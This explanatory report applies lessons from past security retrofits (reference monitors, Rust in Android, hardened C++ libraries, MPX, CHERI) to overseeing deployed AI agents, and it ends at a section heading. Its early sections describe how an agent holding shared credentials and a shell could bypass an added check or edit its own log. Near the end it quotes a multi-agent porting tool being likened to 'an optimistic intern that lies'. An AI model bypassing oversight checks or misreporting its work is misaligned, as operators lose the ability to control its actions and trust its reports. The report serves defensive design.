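# What past security retrofits teach about adding oversight to deployed AI agents

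## What does it mean to add oversight to an AI agent that is already running?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions in other software, whereas a chatbot only writes answers. Ordinary software called the scaffold, or harness, gives the model instructions and working documents and carries out the actions it requests. Many firms gave their agents broad permissions at the start because that was the quickest way to get them working. They now want to see what the agents do and block some of their actions without halting the work. The operators of shared mainframes, desktop operating systems and corporate accounting packages faced a similar problem when they had to add protection to software that people already depended on.

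Estimates of how many organisations run agents vary widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, conducted in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share was 22 percent and had hardly changed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper with nationally representative data, found that only 18 percent of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and agents can account for only part of that. The two results are compatible because more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for very large companies,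 whereas most firms in a national sample are small.

Most of these agents work under close human supervision, or did at the end of 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 deployment teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. According to a summary of their results in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68 percent of production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. A VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents, described by Plumb (2026) in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, suggests that operators want to keep people involved. In August, 56 percent of respondents either allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone or were building towards that within a year, down from 75 percent in July. Some of the drop may be due to differences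 in who responded, so its size is less reliable than its direction.

### One action, step by step

A hypothetical firm of three hundred people sells scheduling software to dental clinics. Last year, one of its engineers built an operations agent to handle routine support work. To save time, she let it use her credentials (the passwords and access keys she uses to log in to other systems). The agent can use a shell (a command line that can run any program on its machine), the ticket system for customer complaints, and the billing database.

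A clinic writes that the firm charged it twice for March. The scaffold passes the text of the ticket to the model, with a list of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request for the scaffold to run a named function. Here the function is a database query, and the request includes the exact line of code to look up the clinic's payments. The scaffold reads the request, connects to the billing database, logs in with the engineer's password and sends the query. The database software checks that the engineer is allowed to read that table and returns two payments of $480. The scaffold passes this result to the model, which responds with another tool call, an update to mark one of the payments as refunded. The scaffold sends the update using the same password. This changes a record outside the agent, and overnight another program will read the new entry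 and transfer $480 to the clinic.

The model usually runs in a data centre belonging to the company that sells access to it, while the scaffold runs on the firm's own server and the database on a third machine. The model never accessed the database directly. Every effect it had on the outside world passed through ordinary software that the firm controls, so the firm can add a check without altering the model. The check could sit in the scaffold, in the database or somewhere between them.

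The database did check the request. It uses access control, in which software enforces rules on who or what may do which operation on which object. But those rules, called its policy, refer to the engineer, and the request came in her name. The database cannot distinguish her requests from her agent's, and its log will list the refund under her name. Her account can also delete whole tables, because she needs to do that once or twice a year.

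### What oversight covers

Overseeing a running AI agent can mean recording its actions, limiting them, requiring a person to approve them, or stopping and undoing them. Most operators will want a mixture of these.

Recording disturbs the work least. A useful record of the refund would include the ticket, the tool call, the result and the fact that an agent made the request. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) discuss recording a breach instead of preventing it. They compare this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get at the papers but the next user will see the damage. They found that computers seldom used this approach, because a clever attacker can repair the damage and alter the record. The operations agent might be able to alter its log too, since it has a shell on the machine where its scaffold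 keeps the log, so the firm would have to send the log somewhere the agent cannot write.

A limit might restrict the agent to refunds under $200, or prevent it from deleting anything. With approval, the engineer would confirm each refund above the limit before the scaffold sends it. This is a version of what Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege, the principle behind a safe-deposit box that needs two keys, so that a single mistake or deception is not enough to open it. Approval takes the engineer's time, and also her attention if the requests come often.

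Stopping an agent is difficult because the interruption can leave a task half done. If the firm cancels the password halfway through, the payment may already be marked as refunded while the ticket stays open, and a colleague may refund it again. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the same difficulty with human users. Letting someone finish may be unacceptable once the owner realises that a file is sensitive, but withdrawing access immediately can severely disrupt that person's work. The firm can undo only some actions. It can restore a database entry from a backup, but it cannot recall an email, and it can get $480 back from a clinic only by asking.

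### Protection designed in, and protection added later

A retrofit is a protection added to a system already in use. If the dental-software firm had planned for oversight, the agent would have its own account. It would also have a single function that refunds one payment on one open ticket, up to a fixed amount, instead of a shell and free access to the database. The agent now closes forty tickets a day, and nobody wrote down which permissions that requires. Some of those tickets surely depend on access that no careful designer would have granted. A new rule that is slightly wrong will therefore break something customers notice, and the firm has to find out what the agent needs while the agent keeps working.

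In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to work out what an added check must achieve. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) assumed an adversary who already has a legitimate account and can write programs. Keeping outsiders off the machine does not stop such a person. The study proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a subject (a user or a program) to use an object (a file, a device or another program) against a list of what that subject may do. The list can be drawn as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing, in each cell. In the firm's table, the agent has no row of its own and uses the engineer's.

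Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- it must be tamper-proof;
- it must always be invoked;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

His example of a failure was a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs called the operating system to read or write data on a device, and most of that system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system didn't qualify as a reference monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

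The operations agent has much the same flaw. If the firm adds a check to the scaffold's database function, the agent can still bypass it by starting the database's own command-line program from the shell and logging in with the same password. If the scaffold's files are on the machine that the shell controls, the agent can also edit the check. Anderson reasoned that any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards as the monitor. For this firm, that would apply to every program the agent can start from the shell.

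Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder included the second requirement among eight design principles, under the name complete mediation: every access to every object must be checked for authority. They applied it to start-up, recovery and maintenance too, when designers tend to forget it. They also noted that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Shared credentials make that impossible. Another of the eight principles is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the permissions their job requires. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, so it would help even if the agent just misread a ticket. It also leaves fewer programs and users to investigate when something goes wrong. A system needs both principles. The billing database checks every request but allows almost all of them, because the engineer's account may do almost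 anything.

### Log-only mode

A third principle on the same list is hard to apply to a live system. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to start from no access and grant permissions one by one, because this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a necessary permission is missing, the system refuses a legitimate request and somebody complains, whereas a danger missing from a list of prohibitions gets through and perhaps nobody finds out. This is sound advice for a system still being designed, but when an agent is already in production, each forgotten permission causes an outage.

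The usual way around this is log-only mode, in which the check records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. *Retrofitting Legacy Code for Authorization Policy Enforcement* (Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha, 2006) shows why this is technically easy. In its scheme, the reference monitor only decides whether each request is allowed, and a separate enforcer acts on that decision. The enforcer can either shut out the program that made a forbidden request or just record the violation. An operator can therefore try out a policy on real work and later switch to blocking without changing the rules.

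The dental-software firm might begin with a rule that the agent may write only to the payments table. After three weeks in log-only mode, the firm finds that the agent also writes to a credit notes table on the last day of the month, for a good reason that everyone had forgotten. The firm corrects the rule before it blocks those writes. However, the rule protected nothing during the three weeks. The log also covers only what the agent did in that period, so it can miss a task that runs once a year. And if the firm permits everything it finds in the log, the rule will allow things the agent should not be doing.

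### The argument that security cannot be bolted on

If designers do not build security into a system from its inception, Anderson wrote, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Manufacturers at the time had designed their systems for honest customers, and the existing controls were meant to contain accidents. Without a model of who may do what, nobody could tell where in the operating system the checks belonged, or whether the latest patch had closed the last gap. Hiring experts to break in could not confirm that a system was secure either, because every such team the panel knew of had succeeded, and a team that failed would have shown only that it had found no gap.

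Ganapathy and colleagues accept that the best way to build a secure system is to design it for security, but they observe that developers rarely do. Economic and practical pressures lead developers to put functions and speed first, so products often ship with inadequate protection, and the rest is added when the need arises. Linux got its framework for mandatory access control this way. The US National Security Agency also spent about two years manually retrofitting the X server, the program that manages windows on many Unix-like systems. The record is mixed, and Ganapathy and colleagues note that other researchers have found security holes in code retrofitted by hand.

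The two sides are partly answering different questions. Anderson wanted a system that the Air Force could certify against a hostile programmer with an account on the machine, and a single remaining gap would defeat that purpose. A firm that wants fewer wrong refunds benefits from a check that catches most of them. Designing security in from the start did not guarantee it either. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that even systems built with security as an important objective contained flaws that let users bypass the controls. Ganapathy and colleagues made their retrofit easier by assuming that the server they were modifying would not actively try to defeat the added checks, which is less certain of an agent that can write and run code.

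Anderson made an exception for a restricted query system. He thought the Air Force could run one with reasonable security on existing machines if the query program checked every reference to the data, and if its users had no other facilities and could not use it for general programming. Trusted staff would have to build and maintain the system, because the underlying software could contain a backdoor. An agent with a shell can do general programming, so the exception does not cover it. If the firm took away the shell and left the agent a few narrow functions for tickets and refunds, the agent would be much closer to the case in which Anderson expected an added check to work.

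## How was unsafe code made safer without being rewritten?

Google has roughly a billion lines of C++ code, according to *Safety at Scale* (Yasuda, 2025), a talk by one of its engineers. C++ lets a faulty program read or write memory it should not access, and attackers have exploited such faults for decades. Rewriting all of that code was not feasible, so Google tried two retrofits. In Android, its phone operating system, it left most of the old code in place and wrote a growing share of new code in a safer language. In its Chrome browser and on its servers, it added a check to a library that its C++ programs already used. Google has published several years of results for both retrofits, and most of the figures below are its own.

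### Reading item 42 of a three-item list

Suppose a program written in C keeps a list of three numbers in memory. Each number takes up four bytes, and the list begins at address 1000. To find an item, the program multiplies its position by four and adds 1000. Positions start at zero, so the three items are at 1000, 1004 and 1008. If a miscalculation, or a number that an attacker typed in, makes the program look up item 42, the same arithmetic gives address 1168. The program reads the four bytes there, which may be part of somebody's password. If the program writes to item 42, it overwrites whatever was there, and an attacker who controls the new value may be able to take over the program.

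Memory safety is the guarantee that a program reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use. C and C++ don't provide it. When a program accesses an item in a list, both languages leave it to the programmer to check that the item's position is within the list's length, because checking every access takes time. Common C++ libraries "assume correct callers 'for speed'", according to *Memory safety* by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The result of a bad access is undefined, so the program may crash, return nonsense or seem to work for years. Java, Python, Go and Rust check the position by default.

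Reading past the end of a list is a spatial error. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) attributes 40 percent of real-world memory-safety attacks over about a decade to spatial errors. A temporal error involves memory that the program has already given back. In a use-after-free, for example, one part of the program gives up the list, another part stores a customer record in the same place, and the first part goes on reading as if the list were still there. The two retrofits differ in how much they do about temporal errors.

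### New code in Rust, old code left alone

Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages. For low-level parts of the system, where Java is unsuitable, it adopted Rust, which gives programmers about as much control over the machine as C++ does. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. A running Rust program also checks that a position in a list exists before using it. The team kept fixing bugs in its old C and C++ code but otherwise mostly left it alone.

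New Rust code has to work with old C++ code, so this strategy depends on interoperability between the two languages. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) calls interoperability "the new rewrite". Google built tools for it and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for the same purpose.

In 2019, memory-safety errors accounted for 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use). By 2024 the share had fallen to 24 percent, although most of the code was still in unsafe languages. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that it dropped below 20 percent in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, to a projected 36 for 2024, so the share did not fall simply because other kinds of flaw became more common. The one exception was a small rise in 2023, when Android received unusually many vulnerability reports.

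Android's more recent totals are harder to interpret. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes one month's fixes, including one for a critical flaw that lets an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its user. The total covers every kind of vulnerability, so it doesn't show whether the memory-safety share has kept falling.

### Why old code grows safer

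It seems odd that vulnerabilities should fall so fast when most of the unsafe code is still there. Google's explanation is that people keep finding and fixing the flaws in old code, and that if nobody adds new ones, the supply runs down. If each remaining flaw has the same chance of being found in any given year, the number left shrinks by a constant proportion, like a radioactive material. The share of flaws still present after *t* years is then

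e^(−t/λ)

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw, from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. Google uses an average of 2.5 years, based on Android and Chromium. After five years the share is e^(−5/2.5), or e^(−2), which is about 0.135. Five-year-old code therefore has about one-seventh as many vulnerabilities per line as new code (1 divided by 0.135 is 7.4).

Google also gives a more cautious figure of 3.4, which comes from an independent study of open-source software. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, collected 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 11 projects written mainly in C and C++. They traced each fix back through the project's history to estimate when the flaw had entered the code. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, and an exponential curve fitted the data well up to about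 5,000 days. With these two averages, 100 flaws in code that nobody changes except to fix it would dwindle as follows:

| Years since the code was new | Flaws left, average lifetime 2.5 years | Flaws left, average lifetime 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 67 | 78 |
| 3 | 30 | 48 |
| 5 | 14 | 30 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |

The same arithmetic explains why Google concentrated on new code. If a team's work adds 100 flaws a year and flaws last 2.5 years on average, the total settles at 250, where people find flaws as fast as the team adds them. If the team then wrote all its new code in a language that prevented such flaws, and rewrote none of the old code, the total would fall to 168 after one year and 34 after five. Rewriting five-year-old code would have been a poor use of effort, because each rewritten line would remove only about a seventh as many flaws as each new line in the safer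 language would prevent.

No large team can switch to safe languages at once. Google's simulation assumed that the move takes ten years and that the code base doubles every six. In the simulation, vulnerabilities fell sharply towards the end of the period even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 22 years of vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD and nine years in the browser Firefox. They found that both became more secure with age, which independently supports the general pattern. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors, which fits Google's view that the problem is new code.

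The rate of decay is much less certain. In the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, the average lifetime of a flaw ranged from about two years in Chromium to nearly nine in Tcpdump, a tool for recording network traffic, so an operator cannot assume Android's figure applies to other software. Lifetimes were also growing by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought the more likely explanation was that projects were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them. If developers had instead been working through a backlog of old flaws and adding few new ones, the shape of the curve should have changed, and it did not. The averages also leave out flaws that nobody has found, so they may make old code look safer than it is.

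AI tools have begun to test this. In July 2026, Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) described an AI system that searches Chrome's code for vulnerabilities and had found one more than 13 years old. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* (2026) reports that the flaw was a failure to validate data, unrelated to memory. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, about one flaw in 180 should last 13 years, so finding one is not surprising. It is more troubling that two Chrome releases fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 combined. Unless most of those bugs were recent, Chrome's older code held far more flaws than the earlier rate of discovery suggested.

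The averages behind the decay formula come from years when people and simpler tools searched for flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited. Faster searching should shorten the life of flaws in software whose owners patch quickly, but attackers may exploit flaws in old code before slower owners fix them.

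### How much safer the Rust code is

By late 2025, Android contained about five million lines of Rust, and its developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them. That is a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. Vander Stoep describes this as a more than thousandfold reduction.

The gap is too wide to be explained by the uncertainty of an estimate based on one flaw, or by people having had less time to search the young Rust code. Flaws have an average lifetime of 2.5 years, so people would find more than half of them within two years if they searched Rust as hard as they search C++. Even if developers found ten more flaws in the same five million lines, the density would still be about 450 times lower than in the old code.

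The one flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was in CrabbyAVIF, a component that decodes images. The flaw could make the component write past the end of a block of memory. Rust allows this only in sections the programmer has marked "unsafe", where code may do things the compiler cannot verify, such as calling C functions or controlling hardware. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in such sections. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and might have let an attacker run code remotely.

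Google fixed the flaw before any public release. Even without the fix, Scudo, the Android component that allocates memory to programs, would have made the flaw useless to an attacker. Scudo surrounds certain blocks of memory with guard pages that no program may touch, so the bad write caused a crash instead of silently corrupting other data. The crash reports did not clearly show that an overflow was the cause, which delayed the response, and Google has since corrected them. Scudo is Android's default allocator, but phone makers are not yet required to use it, so some phones would have lacked this second layer of protection.

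Rust also saved the developers work. Engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes after release about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size, and Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in code review. Vander Stoep compared changes by Google's Android developers, many of whom write both languages, so differences in skill probably explain little of this. But engineers may choose Rust for new components and have to use C++ in complicated old ones, which would exaggerate Rust's advantage. Some of the savings came from removing older protections. After Chromium's developers rewrote its QR code generator in Rust, they could remove the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the C++ version had to run, and the generator became 20 times faster.

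### Bounds checks in a library everyone already used

Google's servers ran hundreds of millions of lines of C++ that Rust did not protect, and moving new server code to safer languages would take years. So Google also changed how the existing code behaved by changing the C++ standard library, the collection of ready-made parts that comes with the language, including the usual types for lists and text. In *Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale*, Dionne, Rebert and colleagues call these types the "vocabulary types" of C++ and argue that it is hard to build anything safe around them if they are unsafe.

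If a program requests item 42 of a three-item list, the hardened version of the library compares 42 with the list's length and stops the program before it reads anything. Programmers don't have to edit their code, only rebuild it with a different setting. Google uses libc++, a library maintained by the LLVM project, which offers several levels of checking. LLVM's documentation recommends "fast mode" for most projects, which includes only security-critical checks that take little time however long the list is.

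Google's engineers had expected even this to slow live services too much. They also worried that the check would cause crashes. A read just past the end of a list often does no visible harm, and a service may have been doing it for years, but with the check switched on, it stops the service every time.

Google had already switched on the hardened library in Chrome in 2022. For its servers, it went through three stages:

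1. It first enabled the checks only in tests, where a crash costs a developer some time but no customer notices. This exposed hundreds of bugs.
2. It then left them running in test and pre-production environments, so that teams could fix whatever else came up, and measured the effect on speed.
3. Over several months, it extended them to live services, starting with a small set and watching for crashes and slowdowns.

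Like a log-only mode, the first two stages showed what the check would break before anybody depended on it. Yasuda estimates that roughly a thousand bugs surfaced in each stage, including the last, so testing had missed many that only real traffic triggered.

By late 2024, the checks were on by default in Google's server software, including performance-critical parts of Search, Gmail, Drive, YouTube and Maps. They reduced performance by an average of 0.30 percent, so an operator with 10,000 servers would need about 30 more. The reduction was this small partly because compilers can often detect and remove redundant checks. Google's engineers also removed one unnecessary check, which brought the figure down from 0.35 percent. Across its whole fleet, Google still had to commit a substantial amount of computing power.

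The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some more than a decade old, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. The hardened library disrupted an attack by Google's red team (employees who try to break into the company's own systems) and would have prevented an earlier one. Segmentation faults, the crashes that occur when a program touches memory outside its allotted area, fell by 30 percent, which Google credits to the bug fixes. Some of the drop may come from crashes being recorded differently, because the check stops a program before it makes the bad access that would have counted as a segmentation fault.

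Very few components remained opted out, and Google said it was working to reduce that number. A few code paths where speed matters most also skip the check, but programmers must write the unsafe access explicitly, and reviewers examine each one. This is a reasonable way to handle exceptions because anyone can search the code for them.

Other organisations can now copy the retrofit more easily. *C++26* (Dargo, 2026) explains that all three major versions of the C++ standard library already had some hardening, but each worked differently. The 2026 C++ standard defines a common form of hardening, and its proposers relied on Google's production figures to argue for it. Sutter notes that Apple has also deployed the hardened library across its platforms.

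### What the two retrofits leave unprotected

The hardened library checks only accesses that go through the library. C++ code can also use a raw pointer, which is a memory address with no record of the list's length, so 42 can't be checked against that length. Google's code declares around ten million pointers. Engineers can replace them with types that carry a length, but a program often creates a list in one place and uses it in another, so a conversion tool has to trace each pointer through the code. Chrome has gone furthest in making this change. By July 2026, 97 percent of Google's own Chrome code passed strict warnings about unsafe accesses. But Chrome also depends on more than 2,300 outside components, and Google was only starting to extend the requirement to major graphics libraries.

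Bounds checks also don't catch use-after-free errors. Checking for those while a program runs adds several times as much overhead as checking bounds, although hardware can take over some of the work. Google tried to catch them at compile time by adding notes to its core libraries about how long each piece of memory must last. The compiler then flagged about a thousand existing mistakes, but the method would have prevented only about 17 percent of the use-after-free errors that Yasuda counted in production. Chrome uses run-time protections against these errors, which slow it somewhat, but Google expects such measures to reach diminishing returns within a few years and regards Rust as the long-term answer.

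Android's approach, by contrast, prevents both kinds of error in new code but leaves the old code exposed until people find the flaws. That wait can be too long for code that handles files from strangers, so Google makes exceptions and rewrites small, dangerous pieces. Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts are now in Rust, and InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes an AI-assisted translation of another image library.

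Rust code can also have vulnerabilities. An AI-assisted search for bugs in Rust projects, published by Openwall (2026), confirmed crashes on hostile input, extreme slowdowns on certain inputs, and logic errors. corrode analyses one such error in a file-installation program. The program deletes the old file and then creates a new one under the same name. Between the two steps, a local attacker can put a link there to a target of their choice, and the program, which has higher privileges than the attacker, writes to that target. Every memory access is correct, so Rust's memory-safety checks do not prevent the attack.

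A more serious problem for this strategy is that Rust's guarantee depends on its standard library, parts of which are unsafe code. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports memory-safety bugs in that library, including some that a programmer can trigger without writing any unsafe code. A bug in the library can affect every program that uses the faulty function, though a single fix can repair them all once their owners rebuild them.

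### Applying this to agents

Android's experience suggests that a firm should protect new agents first. Suppose the dental-software firm plans a second agent, which will answer questions about appointments. The firm can give this agent its own account and three or four narrow functions from the first day. No customer depends on the agent yet, so a missing permission leads to a complaint from a tester rather than an outage. The firm also has one fewer agent to retrofit later for each new one it builds this way.

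But unlike Android's old code, the old operations agent will not become safer over time. If it can delete billing tables today, it will still be able to in five years unless somebody removes that permission. Starting with new agents stops the problem from growing, but the firm still has to remove the old agent's unneeded permissions.

The firm can follow the example of Google's library and put the check in shared code. Agents that run on the same scaffold all rely on the same code to carry out their tool calls, so a check there covers every one of them without changes to their instructions or models. The firm can switch it on in tests, then for one agent with real tickets, and then for the rest. It should expect the last step to turn up problems that the tests missed. It should write any exemption into the code, with a name beside it, so that somebody can review it.

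The operations agent's shell is like a raw pointer, because commands typed there bypass the shared code. Google is still converting its pointers years after it switched on the library checks. The firm has only one shell to replace, but it must first find out which of the forty tickets a day depend on it.

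## Why was one hardware protection abandoned while another is still being adopted?

Google's library checks miss any access that a C++ program makes through a raw pointer. The processor carries out every access, including these, so chip designers have tried to build protection into the hardware. Intel introduced Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) in its processors in 2015. Within about five years, the GCC compiler and the Linux operating system had dropped support for MPX, and Intel had said that future chips would not include it. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International started a more thorough redesign, CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), in 2010. Most programs need very little editing to run on CHERI, yet its first commercial chips are only now coming to market.

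### MPX kept the limits in a separate table

An MPX processor has seven extra instructions and four extra registers, which are small, fast storage slots. Each register holds the lowest and highest address that one pointer may reach. For the list of three numbers at address 1000, the compiler adds an instruction that records the bounds 1000 and 1011. Before each access to the list, it adds two more instructions that compare the address with the lower and upper bounds. A request for item 42 leads to address 1168, which is above the upper bound, so the processor raises an exception that normally stops the program.

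Real programs have far more than four pointers, so most bounds must be kept in memory. MPX stores them in separate tables and leaves the pointers unchanged. To find a pointer's bounds, the processor uses part of the address where the pointer is stored to pick a directory entry, which leads to a table. It then uses another part of the address to pick a row in that table. Each row has four 64-bit fields, so an 8-byte pointer can need another 32 bytes of bookkeeping.

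A protected program can still exchange pointers with old libraries built without MPX, but such a library may change a pointer without updating its row in the table. Each row therefore contains a copy of the pointer. If the copy no longer matches, the processor treats the pointer as having no limits. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default.

### Slow, leaky and hard to switch on

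*Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2018) tested MPX on 38 benchmark programs and compared it with protections that need no special hardware. With MPX, programs ran about 50 percent slower on average and up to four times slower in the worst case, and they used roughly twice as much memory. Developers rarely adopt a protection that slows programs by more than 10 to 20 percent. AddressSanitizer, a software tool that surrounds each object in memory with forbidden zones, was as fast as MPX compiled with Intel's compiler and faster than MPX compiled with GCC.

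Much of the delay came from the tables, because each lookup took two extra memory reads and several steps of arithmetic. Some of the checks also had to wait for a single unit inside the processor. Older Intel chips skip the MPX instructions, but protected programs still ran at least 15 percent slower on them. A software supplier that shipped one version to everybody would therefore have slowed down programs for customers with older chips without protecting them.

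How well MPX stopped attacks depended heavily on the settings. In a standard set of attacks, 64 succeeded against an unprotected program built with GCC, and 41 of them still succeeded with MPX at GCC's default settings, partly because a bug in a memory-copying function erased the bounds. Changing two settings stopped all 64 attacks, but one of those settings made 89 percent of the benchmark programs fail because pointers returned by unprotected libraries had the wrong bounds.

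MPX did not detect temporal errors such as use-after-free. It could also fail in programs with several threads, which run at the same time and share memory, because the processor fetched a pointer and its bounds in two separate steps. If another thread changed both between those steps, the program had one object's pointer and another's bounds, which could cause a false alarm or hide a real overflow.

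Between 8 and 13 percent of the programs needed substantial changes to run correctly, and another 18 percent needed small ones. Several relied on practices that the C standard forbids but compilers accept, such as using the first field of a record to reach the other fields. Oleksenko and colleagues knew of no successful use of MPX for complete memory safety.

GCC then dropped MPX in version 9. Larabel (2020), in *Gutting Out Intel MPX Support To Be Finished Up*, explains that Linux developers had little reason to keep their MPX code without a compiler that used it. Few people used MPX, and hardly anyone was working on the code. The developers removed the last 1,600 or so lines in Linux 5.6.

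### CHERI builds the limits into the pointer

On a conventional processor a pointer is just a number, and a program can use any number as an address. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource, in this case a stretch of memory, and grants the right to use it. On a 64-bit processor it takes up 128 bits of memory plus one hidden bit, and it has four parts:

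- the address, which works like an ordinary pointer;
- the bounds, a base and a top, which permit access to an address *A* only if base ≤ *A* < top;
- the permissions, such as whether the program may read, write or execute what is stored there;
- the validity tag, which is the hidden bit and shows whether the capability is genuine.

For the three-item list, the base is 1000 and the top is 1012. The processor checks every byte of every access against these bounds, so a request for item 42 fails. MPX checked an access only where the compiler had inserted a check. When CHERI software uses capabilities for all its pointers, the check meets Anderson's requirement that it always be invoked.

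The tag prevents forgery. The specification from RISC-V International (2024), which maintains an open processor standard, requires the hardware to manage the tags and gives programs no way to set one directly. If a program writes ordinary data over any part of a stored capability, the hardware clears the tag, and any later attempt to access memory through that capability raises an exception. An attacker who overwrites a pointer with an address of their choice therefore can't use it to access memory.

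A program can make a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one cannot have wider bounds or more permissions. When the machine starts, the operating system receives capabilities that cover all of memory. It gives each program narrower ones, and the program's memory allocator narrows them further, to the point where one covers only the three-item list. This applies the principle of least privilege to individual pointers. Each capability also stores the bounds together with the address, so a thread cannot load one without the other.

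To provide these guarantees, CHERI doubles the size of pointers. Even then, the bounds fit only because CHERI compresses them, much as a calculator rounds a very large number. The bounds are less precise for large blocks of memory, so the allocator has to leave padding between blocks.

CHERI deals with use-after-free separately, through revocation. When a program releases a block of memory, the allocator puts the block in quarantine. The system then searches the program's memory for capabilities that still point to the block and clears their tags before the allocator can reuse it. Revocation protects memory that a program requests while it runs, but not the stack, where functions keep their temporary variables.

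### Why most code only needs recompiling

A C programmer writes a pointer the same way whether it takes up 8 bytes or 16. The CHERI compiler turns each pointer into a capability, and the compiler, allocator and operating system together set the bounds. But older code often treats a pointer as an ordinary number and stores it in a variable of type "long", which has room for the address but not for the bounds or the tag. The program then fails when it tries to use that address. The usual fix is to give the variable a type that can hold a capability.

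Such shortcuts are rare in modern applications but common in low-level software. Kernels (the cores of operating systems) and language runtimes (the programs that run code written in languages such as JavaScript) constantly convert between addresses and numbers. *Porting Software to CHERI* (Jenkinson, 2024) puts the share of lines that typically change at 0.1 to 0.25 percent for web services and 1 to 2 percent for kernels and runtimes.

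In *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021) adapted a complete desktop, including its display server, libraries and applications. The Chromium figures come from Davis (2026), *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*. The kernel in the table is from FreeBSD, a free operating system. Its timeline comes from *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* by Li, Zhang and colleagues, who reconstructed it from the record of code changes.

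| Software | Size in lines | Lines changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source desktop | about 6 million | 0.026% | 3 staff-months |
| Chromium base code | about 27 million | 0.045% | about 18 staff-months so far, for Chromium as a whole |
| V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine | about 2 million | 0.8% | included above |
| FreeBSD kernel | not given | 16,850 lines added or removed | 7 months |

The desktop needed about 1,600 changed lines. V8 needed about 16,000, while a base code 13 times its size needed roughly 12,000. An operator should therefore consider the kind of software it has before the amount.

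These figures are for working prototypes. Watson and colleagues ran the desktop on an emulator, a program that imitates a chip, and did limited testing. After 18 staff-months of work, Chromium was only close to functional browsing. Watson, Jenkinson and Davis all work for Capabilities Limited, a consultancy with close ties to CHERI's developers. Li and colleagues, at the University of Utah, give a more independent view of the kernel work. The seven months followed about seven years in which the same project had adapted FreeBSD to run capability-based programs. Once the core of the kernel was ready, device drivers often needed changes to only a couple of lines each.

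A count of changed lines is also a poor measure of how hard those lines are to find. Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake*, gave nine C programmers an hour to adapt an 89-line program, after they had read two CHERI manuals. The solution was to change the types of five variables, and six of the nine managed it. Five participants thought that if they ignored the compiler's warnings, the program would still run, just without CHERI's protection, but it would have failed. One warning was especially misleading, because changing the type in one function made it disappear but left the fault in place.

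AI tools may take over much of this work. *CHERI-PIT* (Musliner, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to adapt programs automatically. It ported large applications such as the nginx web server and the Postgres database with 80 to 100 percent success. It reduced thousands of compiler warnings to a few dozen or none in minutes to hours. A newer version built from several agents handles changes across files better but is less reliable, and Musliner likens it to "an optimistic intern that lies". Someone still has to run and test the ported program, because a warning can disappear while the fault remains.

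### How many attacks CHERI would stop

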